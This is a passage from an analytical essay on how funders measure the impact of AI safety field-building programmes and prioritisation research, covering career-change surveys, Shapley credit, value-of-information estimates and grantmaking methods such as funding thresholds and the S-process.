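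But these answers don't show how often a programme works. Suppose 60 of 300 respondents name a summer school that has taught 200 people, and another 60 name a website that 200,000 people have read. The two get the same score, although the school may have influenced 30% of its students and the website only 0.03% of its readers. The survey also misses people a programme put off. If a student group brings in 10 people and drives away 20 equally good ones, the survey can count only the 10 who joined.

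Costs are missing too. 80,000 Hours (2025) estimates that it spent about $13.2 million from 2020 to 2022, the years that the 2023 survey mostly covers. That is about $200,000 for each of the 66 people who named it. The true cost per career could be much lower, because the survey reached only part of the field and 80,000 Hours also works on other problems. It could be much higher, because many of the 66 might have ended up in the same jobs without 80,000 Hours.

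The way Coefficient Giving found its respondents probably raised the 60% figure. Bergal says that staff recruited them ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and that respondents may have thought of funded programmes because the funder was asking. If a quarter of the respondents came through such organisations and all named a funded programme, only 47% of the others did.

Bergal's team has 11 staff, about a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking capacity. Rose described the 2020 results as one input among many in the team's decisions. Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of the biases, and warns against treating the 2023 results as up to date. That warning matters a lot because the budget passed $150 million in 2025. MATS and BlueDot are now among the team's biggest grantees, but only six people named MATS and five named BlueDot's course, because both programmes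 were small or new in the years covered. The survey is fairly good evidence that student groups, career advice and conferences can redirect careers, but it gives very little evidence about the effects of the largest current grants.

### How 80,000 Hours counts career changes

80,000 Hours has written more about measuring career changes than any other organisation in the field, and it has changed its method several times. It originally counted "significant plan changes", which were shifts of at least 20% in someone's plans that were plausibly due to 80,000 Hours. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reports 107 of these by December 2013, more than 60 of them found through a survey of users.

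That measure counted a student who switched to a slightly better course as much as a scientist who moved into AI safety. 80,000 Hours therefore introduced the impact-adjusted significant plan change, rating each case 0.1, 1 or 10, and later also 100 or 1,000. A typical 1 was someone who had pledged a tenth of their income to effective charities because of 80,000 Hours, and a 10 counted ten times as much.

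With such a scale, a few cases can determine the total. Ajeya Cotra contacted some of the people behind the top-rated changes in the 2018 review and asked them in more detail what they would have done otherwise. Some described a much smaller role for 80,000 Hours than it had claimed. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two. Five changes with ratings of 100 or more did not meet the stricter standard that 80,000 Hours then adopted. If each lost its whole rating, the total fell by the equivalent of at least 500 pledges.

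80,000 Hours concluded that it had been too ready to believe that it caused changes, especially when people already had friends in the effective altruism community who might have helped them switch anyway. When valuing speed-ups, its old method had also not properly subtracted what someone who joins the field a year early would otherwise have learned in that year.

80,000 Hours replaced the ratings with two measures. The first, "criteria-based plan changes", is quick to count. It includes people who took a different job or graduate course, if there is at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. The second, "top plan changes", covers the few cases that staff investigate in depth and value in discounted impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs). A DIPY is similar to a QARY but not limited to research. It counts years of work at the peak of a career, adjusted for how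 much good the work does and discounted for delay.

The estimated cost per change depends heavily on which of the two measures is used. For 2020, Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reports 188 criteria-based changes and 11 top ones, after removing an earlier case that no longer met the standard. 80,000 Hours spent about $3.15 million that year, or roughly $17,000 per criteria-based change and $286,000 per top change. Neither figure is exact, because some of these people will have changed course in earlier years. Todd also reports fewer changes for 2018 and 2019 than for 2017, despite a higher budget. His main hypothesis was that rapid audience growth up to 2017 had given a one-off boost by reaching the people who were easiest to influence.

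In a 2022 survey of users, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Staff classed 266 of these cases as "criteria-based changes" and judged 19 to be the most impressive. The expected number of actual changes among the 266 could be as low as about 80, if each case only just passed the 30% probability threshold.

DIPYs are the closest thing 80,000 Hours has to a measure of value, but its former head of evaluation listed serious problems with them. The results arrive years late and take hundreds of hours to produce. Raters often disagree about the same case, both with each other and with their own earlier ratings. The case studies are confidential, so outsiders can't check them. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours considers several kinds of evidence together. One is the survey by its funder, Coefficient Giving, so when the two organisations agree about 80,000 Hours' impact,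 they are partly relying on the same answers.

A recent advertising decision by 80,000 Hours shows why it is worth tracing people's careers as well as measuring the audience. Between the start of 2023 and mid-2025, the organisation spent $4.8 million on paid marketing, mostly social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships. Newsletter subscribers rose from 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later, and the results generally met or exceeded expectations. An internal analysis then suggested that the adverts cost too much for each especially promising user they attracted, and 80,000 Hours cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million.

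There is no agreed value for different career changes. Coefficient Giving's separate fund for effective giving and careers reports that the organisations it supports move about five or six dollars to charity for every dollar they receive, after adjusting for quality and for gifts that would have happened anyway, but it has no comparable figure for careers. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) lists the value of different career shifts among the fund's open questions.

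### BlueDot's follow-up of its 2022 course

BlueDot Impact avoided one weakness of the surveys by starting with all 342 people it admitted to its 2022 course, out of 450 applicants. From their applications, it judged that 18 already worked on AI safety. Two years later, staff looked up each person's LinkedIn profile, website and other online traces, and sent a survey. They found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety, which is 36% of the 342 (BlueDot reports 37%).

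BlueDot credits the course with 20 new entrants, counting only people whose applications had expressed no interest in an AI safety career and whose later answers suggested that the course had changed their minds. The other 85 had already wanted to enter the field.

This is a more cautious claim than most programmes make, but the rule could be wrong in either direction. Many people who want to enter a competitive field never manage it, so some of the 85 may have got in because of the course. Interest in AI also rose sharply soon after the course, and some of the 20 might have entered the field anyway. If BlueDot's credit were overstated by the same factor of two that Cotra found at 80,000 Hours, the 20 would fall to ten, and the cost per person would rise from £7,500 to £15,000.

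BlueDot Impact has not traced people individually after every course because it takes too much time. For a course in March 2024, it used quicker indicators, such as which participants had missed at most one session. Its *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* calls these "highly lossy proxies for impact" and says they left out many participants whom staff knew to be doing important work.

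### Errors in what people report

Respondents may not know what influenced them. On average, people in the 2020 survey had first heard about effective altruism in 2015, so many were trying to explain decisions from years before. Staff looked closely at 50 replies. In about a fifth, the respondent had included one organisation, author or group among their four main influences, then ranked a different one above it after seeing the list of 34.

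Even people who remember everything accurately have to guess what they would have done without a programme. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that a career grant and a fellowship had been very important to him, but that he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, much more slowly. A survey question about top influences would count both as successes without showing that they mainly saved him time.

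Respondents may also flatter whoever is asking. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents chose influences from a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences themselves. The survey wasn't anonymous, and many respondents worked in a field where Open Philanthropy was the largest funder. Another possible explanation is that some respondents gave it credit for other organisations it funded. Rose's team advised readers to mostly ignore Open Philanthropy's ranking. The wording also affected the rankings of other influences. Local and student groups came first or joint first on the unprompted questions, but fourth or seventh on the prompted ones.

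Survey results can depend as much on who replies as on what they say. About 90% of the people invited to the 2020 survey replied, so non-response can't have distorted it much. Missing replies are a bigger problem for programmes that rely on voluntary reports. In 2019, 80,000 Hours removed a newsletter sign-up form from its homepage, and sign-ups fell by about 40% for eight months. Newsletter subscribers are much more likely to report a career change, so removing the form may have lowered the number of recorded changes without affecting anyone's career. Under-reporting also makes some totals too low. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found jobs or other positions through its job board in 2024, and thinks the true number could be up to three times as high.

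Surveys of successful applicants cannot detect the people they displaced, because nobody contacts those people. A commenter on *80,000 Hours annual review released* had the impression that the main effective altruism organisations usually had several good people to choose from when they hired. 80,000 Hours tries to account for part of this in its headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates. It claims 24 placements from 491 searches since 2023, counting only those where its search made some difference. This count does not show how much better each person was than the employer's next choice.

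### When several programmes claim the same person

Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, told Bergal that the AI safety group at Harvard had probably made a real difference to his path. He joined Redwood after interning there through MATS, and thought he had needed the internship to get the job. The student group, MATS and Redwood could each reasonably claim that he would not be where he is without them.

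Suppose that this is true and that all three were necessary. Each then gets counterfactual credit for one career, because removing any of them would lose that career. Their credit adds up to three careers, although there is only one.

Shapley values divide the credit so that the shares add up to the total. Each programme's share is what it adds when it joins the programmes already counted, averaged over every possible order of joining. If all three are necessary, only the last to join adds anything. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of a career.

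Suppose instead that any one of the three programmes would have been enough. Removing one changes nothing, so each gets zero counterfactual credit, even though together they caused the career. The Shapley values are still a third each, because now only the first programme to arrive adds anything.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. For example, a student might have a 10% chance of an AI safety career with no help, 20% with only a student group or only a course, 40% with only a fellowship, and 90% with all three. The table shows what happens if one of the three is missing.

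| Programme | Chance without it | Counterfactual credit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student group | 60% | 30 points | 21.7 points |
| Course | 70% | 20 points | 16.7 points |
| Fellowship | 40% | 50 points | 41.7 points |
| Total | | 100 points | 80 points |

The three programmes together raised the student's chance by 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%. The Shapley values add up to those 80 points, while the counterfactual credits add up to a quarter more.

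A funder deciding whether to keep one programme, when the others will continue regardless, should use that programme's counterfactual credit. If any one of three programmes would have been enough, closing one loses nothing, yet a funder using Shapley values would still credit it with a third of the impact and might keep paying for it. But counterfactual credit can mislead several funders who decide separately. Suppose a career is worth $300,000, all three programmes are necessary, and each costs $150,000 per successful participant. Each funder sees a gain of $300,000 for $150,000, even though together they spend $450,000 to get it. With Shapley values, each programme's share would be only $100,000, which is less than its cost.

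A funder that pays for all the programmes can avoid much of the double counting within its portfolio by evaluating them as a group. Coefficient Giving supports MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and many student groups, and its 60% figure counts each respondent once, however many of these they named. The figure still doesn't show how many of those people would have entered the field without any of the programmes.

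Sempere called Shapley values "even more impossible" than randomised trials, and it is easy to see why from the example. A single student required eight probabilities with three programmes, and would require 1,024 with ten influences. Survey staff use much simpler rules. For example, when someone in the 2020 survey named 80,000 Hours' coaching as a top influence, staff gave half the credit to 80,000 Hours and half to the coach. The shares add up, but there is no particular reason to think that half is right.

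### Comparing people with and without a place

Asking participants what they would have done without a programme is much less informative than finding out what similar people did without it. Programmes that reject applicants already have a list of similar people. BlueDot rejected 108 applicants in 2022 and had information about their backgrounds and plans, but it followed up only those it admitted. Staff could have looked up the rejected applicants online, as they did for those admitted, without surveying them.

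Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would favour the programme, because it chose the applicants who looked best. Looking only at applicants just above and just below the admission bar largely avoids this bias. If MATS scored its applicants and followed the 30 on each side of the bar in one cohort, chance alone could move the difference in their career outcomes by about 25 percentage points either way. With five cohorts, this margin falls to about 11 points, which is small enough to detect a large effect.

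The result would apply to borderline applicants rather than the strongest fellows. This is useful to a funder considering whether to pay for extra places, because borderline applicants would fill them. MATS's figure of over 80% of alumni working in the field, by contrast, is an average over everyone it accepted. Rejected applicants may join other fellowships, in which case the comparison measures how much better MATS is than those fellowships.

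A lottery for places would be more convincing still, but it would need to be large. BlueDot claims to have brought in 20 people out of 342, an effect of about six percentage points. Reliably detecting a rise from 30% to 36% takes around 1,000 people with a place and 1,000 without. That was not feasible in 2022, but BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people since then. A lottery with only 450 applicants could still have tested the stronger claim that nearly all of the 105 new entrants needed the course, since it would easily have detected the resulting gap of around 30 points.

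Repeating the follow-up would also separate new careers from accelerated ones. If a course only helps people enter the field a year sooner, those who won places will be ahead at first, but the others will catch up. If the gap remains after five years, the course probably brought in people who would otherwise have stayed out.

Lotteries do not solve the problem of displacement, and can make it worse. Suppose 200 people apply for a course, half of them get places by lottery, and all 200 then compete for the same 60 jobs. Without the course, each half would get 30 jobs. With it, the winners get 40 and the losers 20. The study would show a gap of 20 percentage points, but the field would still have only 60 people. It gains only if the ten extra winners do the work better than the ten people they displaced.

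Economists can sometimes measure displacement by offering a programme to many people in some towns and few in others, then comparing total employment in each. AI safety is too close to a single worldwide job market for this to work well, so asking employers about their second choices is probably more practical.

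## Putting a value on prioritisation research

All of the benefit of prioritisation research comes through other people's decisions, so evaluators have less to count than they do for training programmes, where they can at least count the people trained. If a study changes no grants, it makes no difference to what the money achieves, however good it is.

Decision theorists express this with a formula for the value of information:

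value of information = expected value of the best choice after the study − expected value of the best choice now

Suppose a funder can choose project A, which will certainly produce 100 units of good, or project B, which has an even chance of producing 160 units or nothing. B is worth 80 units on average, so the funder would choose A. A study that revealed how much B would produce would let the funder choose B half the time and A the other half, for an average of 130 units. The study is worth 30 units, minus its cost. But if B would produce either 20 or 90 units, the funder would choose A whatever the study found. The study would then be worth nothing, although the funder would learn a lot about B.

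Real studies often find nothing better, and funders often ignore the ones that do. A simple version of the formula allows for both:

net value = money × chance of finding something better × chance that the funder acts × proportional improvement − cost of the study

Suppose a foundation is about to give $20 million to pandemic preparedness. A $200,000 study has a 30% chance of finding projects that reduce risk by 50% more per dollar, and if it does, the foundation has a 50% chance of switching to them. The expected gain is $20 million × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or $1.5 million, and the net value is $1.3 million. Both figures are measured in dollars of the foundation's current grants, so it can calculate them without knowing how much it costs to reduce risk by a basis point. If the foundation has already promised 95% of the money to its grantees, it can move only $1 million. The expected gain then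 falls to $75,000, which is less than the study costs, so the study isn't worth doing.

Waiting for the results can also make the grants less useful. *How should we prioritize cause prioritization* treats prioritisation research as a way of acting later instead of now, because it takes time away from direct work. If the foundation held back its $20 million for a year and the delay made the grants 10% less useful, it would lose $2 million worth of value, more than the study's expected gain.

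### The research module of the 2023 model

Rethink Priorities built this logic into its 2023 cross-cause model. The model's research module covers global health and animal welfare, but not existential risk. *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* (Davis and Greig, 2023) explains how the module works.

The module starts with the money a funder could redirect each year. It multiplies this by the chances that the researchers find such a funder, that their report recommends a change, and that the funder makes it. The result is the money influenced, and the yearly benefit is

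money influenced × (1 ÷ new cost per year of healthy life − 1 ÷ old cost per year of healthy life)

The last step is to multiply by the number of years before the funder would have made the same change anyway.

In one example, a funder pays $1,000 per year of healthy life, and the researchers look for an option that costs $100. There is a 90% chance that their report recommends a change and a 30% chance that the funder then makes it, so the overall chance of a change is 27%. The published results imply that about $950,000 a year could move, so the expected amount moved is about $257,000. That money would buy 257 years of healthy life through the original option and 2,565 through the new one. After allowing for a 1% chance that the recommendation is wrong and makes things worse, Davis and Greig credit the report with 2,262 extra years. The project costs $115,000, including three months of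 one person's time to find the funder.

The research yields about 20 years of healthy life per $1,000 spent, roughly what Rethink Priorities estimated for malaria nets. This is more than the ten years per $1,000 from the option in the report because each dollar of research redirects more than two dollars of grants and makes those grants ten times as effective.

The result depends heavily on the 30% chance that the funder acts. If the chance were only 10%, the research would yield fewer than seven years per $1,000, and a donor would do better to buy nets. Davis and Greig say that this chance and the years of credit are two of the hardest inputs to estimate. They credit the report with one year, and crediting it with two would double its value. They also warn against taking literally what a funder says it would have done without the research.

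They conclude that researchers may do more good by helping a mediocre funder than an excellent one. Cutting an animal welfare funder's cost per unit of benefit from $20 to $10 adds 0.05 units per dollar, while cutting another funder's from $6 to $5 adds only 0.033. The model may understate this advantage, because it assumes improvements are equally easy to find for both, and they are probably harder to find for a funder that already chooses well. But an excellent funder may be much more willing to change. The model also leaves out what it costs a funder to close one programme and start another, and how other donors respond.

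Someone could extend the module to existential risk by replacing years of healthy life with basis points of risk reduction, but the estimates would be much less reliable. If a study concludes that one AI safety project reduces risk twice as much per dollar as another, but the estimate for each is typically wrong by a factor of ten, the chance that it has picked the better project is only about 58%, given no other information. Under the module's assumption that wrong recommendations do as much harm as right ones do good, the study keeps about a sixth of its apparent value.

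### When a million-dollar model pays for itself

By the same formula, Rethink Priorities was far off in suggesting that a 0.001% improvement could justify a million-dollar model. Even on $500 million, that improvement is worth only $5,000. To recover its cost, the model would have to improve the spending by 0.2%, 200 times as much. A 0.001% improvement would be enough only if donors were allocating $100 billion.

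The 0.2% is an average that includes cases where nobody follows the model. If donors have a 27% chance of acting on it, as in Davis and Greig's example, it must improve the spending by about 0.74% when they do.

That is still a low bar if some projects are much better than others. Moving money to a project that does ten times as much good gains nine dollars' worth of benefit per dollar, so moving about $111,000 of the $500 million would pay for the model. It is harder to know which project is ten times as good. The bar is much higher for a small fund. The Cross-Cause Fund first distributed about $700,000, so a million-dollar model would have had to make each dollar do about 2.4 times as much good to justify its cost. Rethink Priorities says it will expand its modelling as the fund grows, which is sensible because the value of information rises with the amount of money at stake. Rethink Priorities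 can also count the benefits to anyone else who changes their giving after using the Donor Compass.

### Asking researchers to compare works

Much research is not done to answer a single funder's question. A paper on how to discount the future might slightly influence hundreds of people, and nobody could list all the grants it affected. Another approach is to ask experts to compare two works and estimate how many times as valuable one is as the other. In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, Moss (2022) considers this more concrete than asking them to value each work separately.

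In 2022, Nuño Sempere asked six researchers he respected to estimate the relative value of 15 works, which ranged from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. He published the results in the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*. The six included Linchuan Zhang, who had asked what a basis point was worth, and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research. Each spent one to two hours using an app that showed two works at a time and asked for the ratio of their values. The app prevented circular rankings, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, but allowed ratios that contradicted each other.

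Sempere scored each work against a reference paper by combining all the chains of comparisons that linked the two. If three chains implied that a work was 60, 20 and 25 times as valuable as the reference, he took the geometric mean, about 31.

The researchers mostly agreed on the order, but their ratios differed widely. Fin Moorhouse's answers implied that the best work was about 126,000 times as valuable as the worst, and Gavin Leech's implied a ratio of about 4 trillion. One commenter defended a very large range by comparing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with a short wiki entry. By the commenter's figures, the book had 100,000 times as many readers, covered a topic 1,000 times as important and contained 1,000 times as many new points, which multiply to a factor of 100 billion. This calculation assumes that value is proportional to each of the three, and a modest change to any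 of those assumptions would change the result a great deal.

Individuals contradicted themselves too. One chain of Yagudin's comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared them directly. Leech tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, yet for one pair his answers implied a ratio of 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

Participants may have disagreed partly because they interpreted the question differently. They were unsure what "value" meant, and Sempere later wrote that he should have told them whether to estimate counterfactual, Shapley or total value. They also worked quickly. Another commenter had little intuition about the counterfactual impact of research without thinking about it deeply, because it depends heavily on particular events, such as one funder making a better decision after reading a report.

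Sempere had hoped to turn the combined ratings into a unit of research value, so that forecasters could predict how highly the group would rate a new project and funders could pay accordingly. After seeing the results, he wanted better ways to collect and average the ratings first. He suggested having participants correct their own inconsistencies and then discuss their disagreements. Averaging can remove random errors but not errors that everyone shares, and six people from one community probably share many. The rankings might help a funder choose between two research topics, but the ratios are too unstable to show whether a $50,000 report is worth more than $50,000 of grants.

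### Evidence that research changed decisions

Researchers can also ask funders whether a report changed what they did. Rethink Priorities surveyed 110 funders and other decision-makers about its work in 2019, and 47 answered. Of these, 27 said the research had changed their beliefs. Respondents also reported that it had influenced seven donations, 13 decisions about what to research, and 22 other actions, mostly unspecified. None had hired anyone or started a charity because of it.

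If the research had no effect on the people who didn't answer, it changed the beliefs of only a quarter of those invited. Respondents were not asked how large the seven donations were, so the donations can't be compared with the cost of the research. As a useful test of reliability, the survey also listed work on climate change that Rethink Priorities had never done. Five people said they had heard of it, although none said it had changed their beliefs.

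Only one series in the survey, Rethink Priorities' articles on nuclear weapons, was about catastrophic risks. Seventeen respondents had read it, and it influenced one donation and two research decisions. Gregory Lewis, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, found the articles very useful but said they had not changed his actions. Funders and researchers can have good reasons to value a report that has no effect on where money goes.

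Rethink Priorities' later claims are larger but no easier to verify. In *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*, Davis, Greig and colleagues (2025) list 180 research outputs, 84 clients and support for people who manage budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars. They add that their animal welfare research helped major funders to "more confidently deploy" almost $10 million in grants. If those funders would have made the same grants with less confidence, the research added nothing to what the grants achieved. If it moved a tenth of the money to projects 50% better, it added about $500,000 worth of benefit, roughly a third of the animal welfare team's total spending that year. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly report outputs and immediate effects. They said they were developing a way to track later effects and planned to present results in 2026.

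An organisation can check its influence by asking people other than its closest clients. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our Latest Influenced-Giving Metrics* describes a survey of donors who give directly to the charities it recommends. The organisation also asked grantmakers whether the recommendations had influenced their funding strategies, and asked charities it had recommended in the past what they had gained financially. These answers can reveal influence that the organisation's own records miss, but respondents still have to guess what would have happened without the recommendations.

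A funder could reduce the guesswork by recording, before it sees the report, how it intends to divide the money and when it next expects to reconsider. An outsider could later compare this plan with the actual grants and ask the funder about any changes. Some changes will have causes other than the report, but the record would keep the funder from misremembering its plan. Follow-up interviews would also help, like those Ajeya Cotra used to check 80,000 Hours' claims.

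Influence is easier to trace when the researchers work for the funder. GiveWell asks its own staff to look for mistakes in its case for its top charities. *Footnotes for “Research Strategy: Cross-Cutting”* gives an example that could change GiveWell's grants. GiveWell may have underestimated death rates across Nigerian states by relying on one data source. It can put a correction like this straight into the calculations it uses to choose grants, without anyone having to persuade an outside client.

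### The 2% estimate

Most prioritisation research compares projects within one cause. Rethink Priorities' *Doing Prioritization Better* (2025) estimates how staff at ten organisations connected with effective altruism divided their time in 2025. The equivalent of about 198 full-time people compared projects within a cause, and 20 compared whole causes, such as global health and catastrophic risks. Only about four, just under 2% of the total, compared specific projects across causes. Most of those four worked at Rethink Priorities.

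These are rough figures for a selection of organisations, and the definition of prioritisation is generous. The total includes 32 people at GovAI, which studies the governance of AI, 15 at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and 45 Open Philanthropy grantmakers. Excluding them would raise the cross-cause share to about 3%. One person at 80,000 Hours had also been doing cross-cause work, but Rethink Priorities reclassified the role when 80,000 Hours decided to focus on AI.

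A commenter on *Doing prioritization better* argued that the split also depends on how finely one divides causes. Comparing farmed animals with wild animals is cross-cause work if they are separate causes, but within-cause work if animal welfare is a single cause. Rethink Priorities agreed that such work can reasonably be labelled in several ways, but replied that it still doesn't compare animal welfare with, say, nuclear security. That reply is convincing on the main point, since none of these adjustments would make cross-cause work common.

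A low share doesn't prove that there is too little prioritisation research. *Doing Prioritization Better* argues that effective altruism may be "radically misallocating" its research effort, but leaves estimating the value of information from each type of research to future work. Rethink Priorities has an interest in the answer, because it was seeking $825,000 in late 2025 to expand its cross-cause research.

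The case for more prioritisation research looks strong given the money involved. Open Philanthropy was giving away about $750 million a year, with an estimated 1.5 full-time staff comparing causes. Rethink Priorities puts the cost of a researcher at $181,000 a year, so one more would pay for themselves by improving that spending by 0.024%. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, an earlier essay, argues that such research is difficult but not impossible, and that people should continue until the returns diminish.

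But that calculation assumes that all $750 million can move between causes. If only 5% could, and the funder had a 10% chance of following the research, the researcher would have to increase the impact of the movable money by almost 5% when the funder did follow the research. Rethink Priorities notes that many people now work for institutions whose money is reserved for one cause, and that few institutions have a mandate to compare causes. One commenter blamed past commitments, deference to prominent organisations and weak incentives to find out what works best. Davis and colleagues write that even rigorous research has little influence without outreach and the right partners.

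Funders can have good reasons not to change course. Grantees need stable funding, and a funder that follows every new argument may abandon projects before they produce anything. Comparisons between causes also depend on moral weights and attitudes to risk, so a funder that has already settled its views on these may reasonably reject a recommendation based on different assumptions. Within a cause, researchers can more often show a funder that switching would achieve more of what the funder already wants.

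Some funders do move money between causes, including Coefficient Giving and, on a much smaller scale, the Cross-Cause Fund. The best opportunity may be the new donors whom Davis and colleagues expect to become interested in effective giving. They have no programmes to close and no grantees who depend on them, so research could influence much more of their money. That is a good reason to fund more cross-cause research now, provided researchers work with particular donors before those donors hire staff and commit to a cause.

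## How funders judge grants without a full model

Funders rarely commission a study before making a longtermist grant. A fund that receives hundreds of applications a year can't estimate how much each would lower existential risk, so its staff ask the easier question of whether a project is better than the others the money could pay for.

### Scores and thresholds

In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund explained how it judged applications. For each one, a fund manager assessed the project and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund supported the project if the average passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023. It then rose to 2.9 because donations had fallen and the fund was receiving more and better applications.

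Managers mostly tried to judge how likely a project was to pass the threshold, so they scored borderline cases carefully and obvious ones roughly. As a result, the scores don't measure how valuable each project was.

In the year to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants, averaging $34,600. If managers spent about an hour on each application, in line with Sempere's figure, the reviews took five months of one person's full-time work. Interviews and reference checks for an applicant nobody at the fund knows can take another five to ten hours. At $100 an hour, ten extra hours on every application would have cost about $3,300 per grant made, almost a tenth of the average grant. Such checks make sense mainly for borderline cases, where they are most likely to change the decision.

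The Long-Term Future Fund tried to show donors what additional donations would fund. Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh ranked six months of applications by score, worked out how far down the list each budget would reach, and invented typical projects for each level. With a six-month budget of $100,000, the fund might pay $40,000 for an important contractor to spend four months at a leading AI safety organisation. With $5 million, it might also pay $15,000 for a Spanish translation of a series of blog posts. With $10 million, it might reach a $2,000 travel grant for a student to present a paper that the managers didn't think particularly useful. If the fund can already cover the higher-ranked projects, a new donation may pay for the student's travel rather than the contractor. *The grant decision boundary*, a later post from the fund, describes disguised versions of projects that it had narrowly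 accepted or rejected.

EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund. People from that fund set up the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, whose *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scale, with a likely threshold between 2.5 and 3.

### Open Philanthropy's ranking of past grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paused most new longtermist commitments in November 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had funded a lot of longtermist work, had just collapsed, and shares in Meta, the source of most of Open Philanthropy's money, had fallen. Demand for grants was also growing. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that open calls that year had turned up hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects.

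*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) explains how Open Philanthropy chose a new funding bar. Staff ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-linked funders. They ranked grants by asking which of any two they would keep if they could keep only one. They could also split a grant and rank an organisation's first $1 million well above its second.

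They then worked out what Open Philanthropy could afford. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, a funder that spends 8% of its initial capital every year will run out in about 20 years, and one that spends 5.5% will run out in about 50. Guided by these figures, they divided the list into tiers and decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would also fund tier 5 projects under some conditions, for example if investigating them took little time. About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have qualified for tier 4 or better, and about 70% for tier 5 or better.

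Karnofsky added that the grants that no longer qualified had not necessarily been bad. Suppose a funder has $100 million, enough to pay for $60 million of projects in tiers 1 to 3 and $40 million in tier 4. Then another funder closes, leaving $40 million of work in the top three tiers without funding. The first funder has to drop all of tier 4 to pay for that work, even though its opinion of the tier 4 projects hasn't changed.

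Karnofsky writes that, in theory, a funder should estimate the value per dollar of all its present and future grants, and make every grant that beats the weakest one it would otherwise make. He had tried this and seen others try, but he never found the estimates convincing enough to overrule his informal conclusions. Open Philanthropy therefore used its budget to set the bar for funding, assuming that longtermist work would get 30% to 50% of all its funding. Its ranking could not test that assumption because it did not include alternatives to longtermist work, such as malaria nets.

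Coefficient Giving still judges grants against a funding bar. If its budget still determines that bar, recently tripling its technical AI safety grants will have lowered it, unless good opportunities grew just as fast.

### Longview's estimates

Longview Philanthropy combines cost-effectiveness estimates with the judgement of its grantmakers. It looks for the best use of an additional dollar across technical research, field-building and policy. When it finds a gap, it may invite proposals, as it has for features built into AI chips that could help enforce rules on their use. It directed over $50 million in 2025 and began 2026 with six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons.

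A rough estimate can help a grantmaker even if nobody trusts the final number. Suppose a campaign for a new law costs $2 million, and a grantmaker thinks that passing the law would do as much good as $100 million of its typical grants. The campaign is then worth funding if it raises the chance of passage by at least two percentage points. The grantmaker still has to judge whether two points is plausible, but that is easier than judging the whole grant. Longview sends the reports on its private funds only to donors, so outsiders can't see how much its estimates influence those funds' grant decisions.

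### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund bases its recommendations on the marginal utility functions of its evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. It calls this method the S-process, short for "simulation process", and says that Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it.

Suppose a recommender called Ana has $150,000 for two applicants, a biosecurity lab and a fellowship. She thinks the first dollar to the lab is worth 10 units of good, and that this value falls steadily to zero at $200,000. For the fellowship, she starts at 6 units and reaches zero at $300,000. If *x* is the money an applicant has already received, the next dollar is worth

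lab: 10 − *x* ÷ 20,000

fellowship: 6 − *x* ÷ 50,000

Ana's software gives out $1,000 at a time, always to the applicant for whom the next dollar is worth more. The first $80,000 goes to the lab. Another dollar to the lab is then worth 6 units, the same as the first dollar to the fellowship, so the remaining money is split between them. Ana ends up giving $100,000 to the lab and $50,000 to the fellowship, and another dollar would be worth 5 units at either.

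A second recommender, Ben, joins with another $150,000. He agrees with Ana about the lab but thinks the fellowship is worthless. They take turns giving $1,000, each counting what the other has already given. Once the lab has $80,000, Ana gives the rest of her money to the fellowship, while Ben keeps giving to the lab.

| | Lab | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, if she is alone | $100,000 | $50,000 |
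| Ana, if Ben also gives | $40,000 | $110,000 |
| Ben | $150,000 | $0 |
| Total from both | $190,000 | $110,000 |

An applicant therefore needs only one enthusiastic supporter. The Long-Term Future Fund instead averages its managers' scores. If one manager scored a project 5 and two others scored it 1, the average would be 2.3, and the fund would have rejected it in 2023. Relying on enthusiasts makes sense if the best projects look strange to most people, but it also makes it easier to fund a project that most evaluators consider a mistake.

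The Survival and Flourishing Fund partly corrects for this with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", an imaginary evaluator that uses the average of everyone's values. In 2025 it directed $3.58 million, including $431,000 of the $756,000 recommended for the Centre for the Governance of AI. None of the three groups of real recommenders gave the centre as much. Tallinn also states how much he values deferring to each recommender, which affects how much money that recommender directs. The three recommenders on the round's Freedom Track directed almost $14 million, about 41% of the total, although the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million.

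### Time pressure and inflated requests

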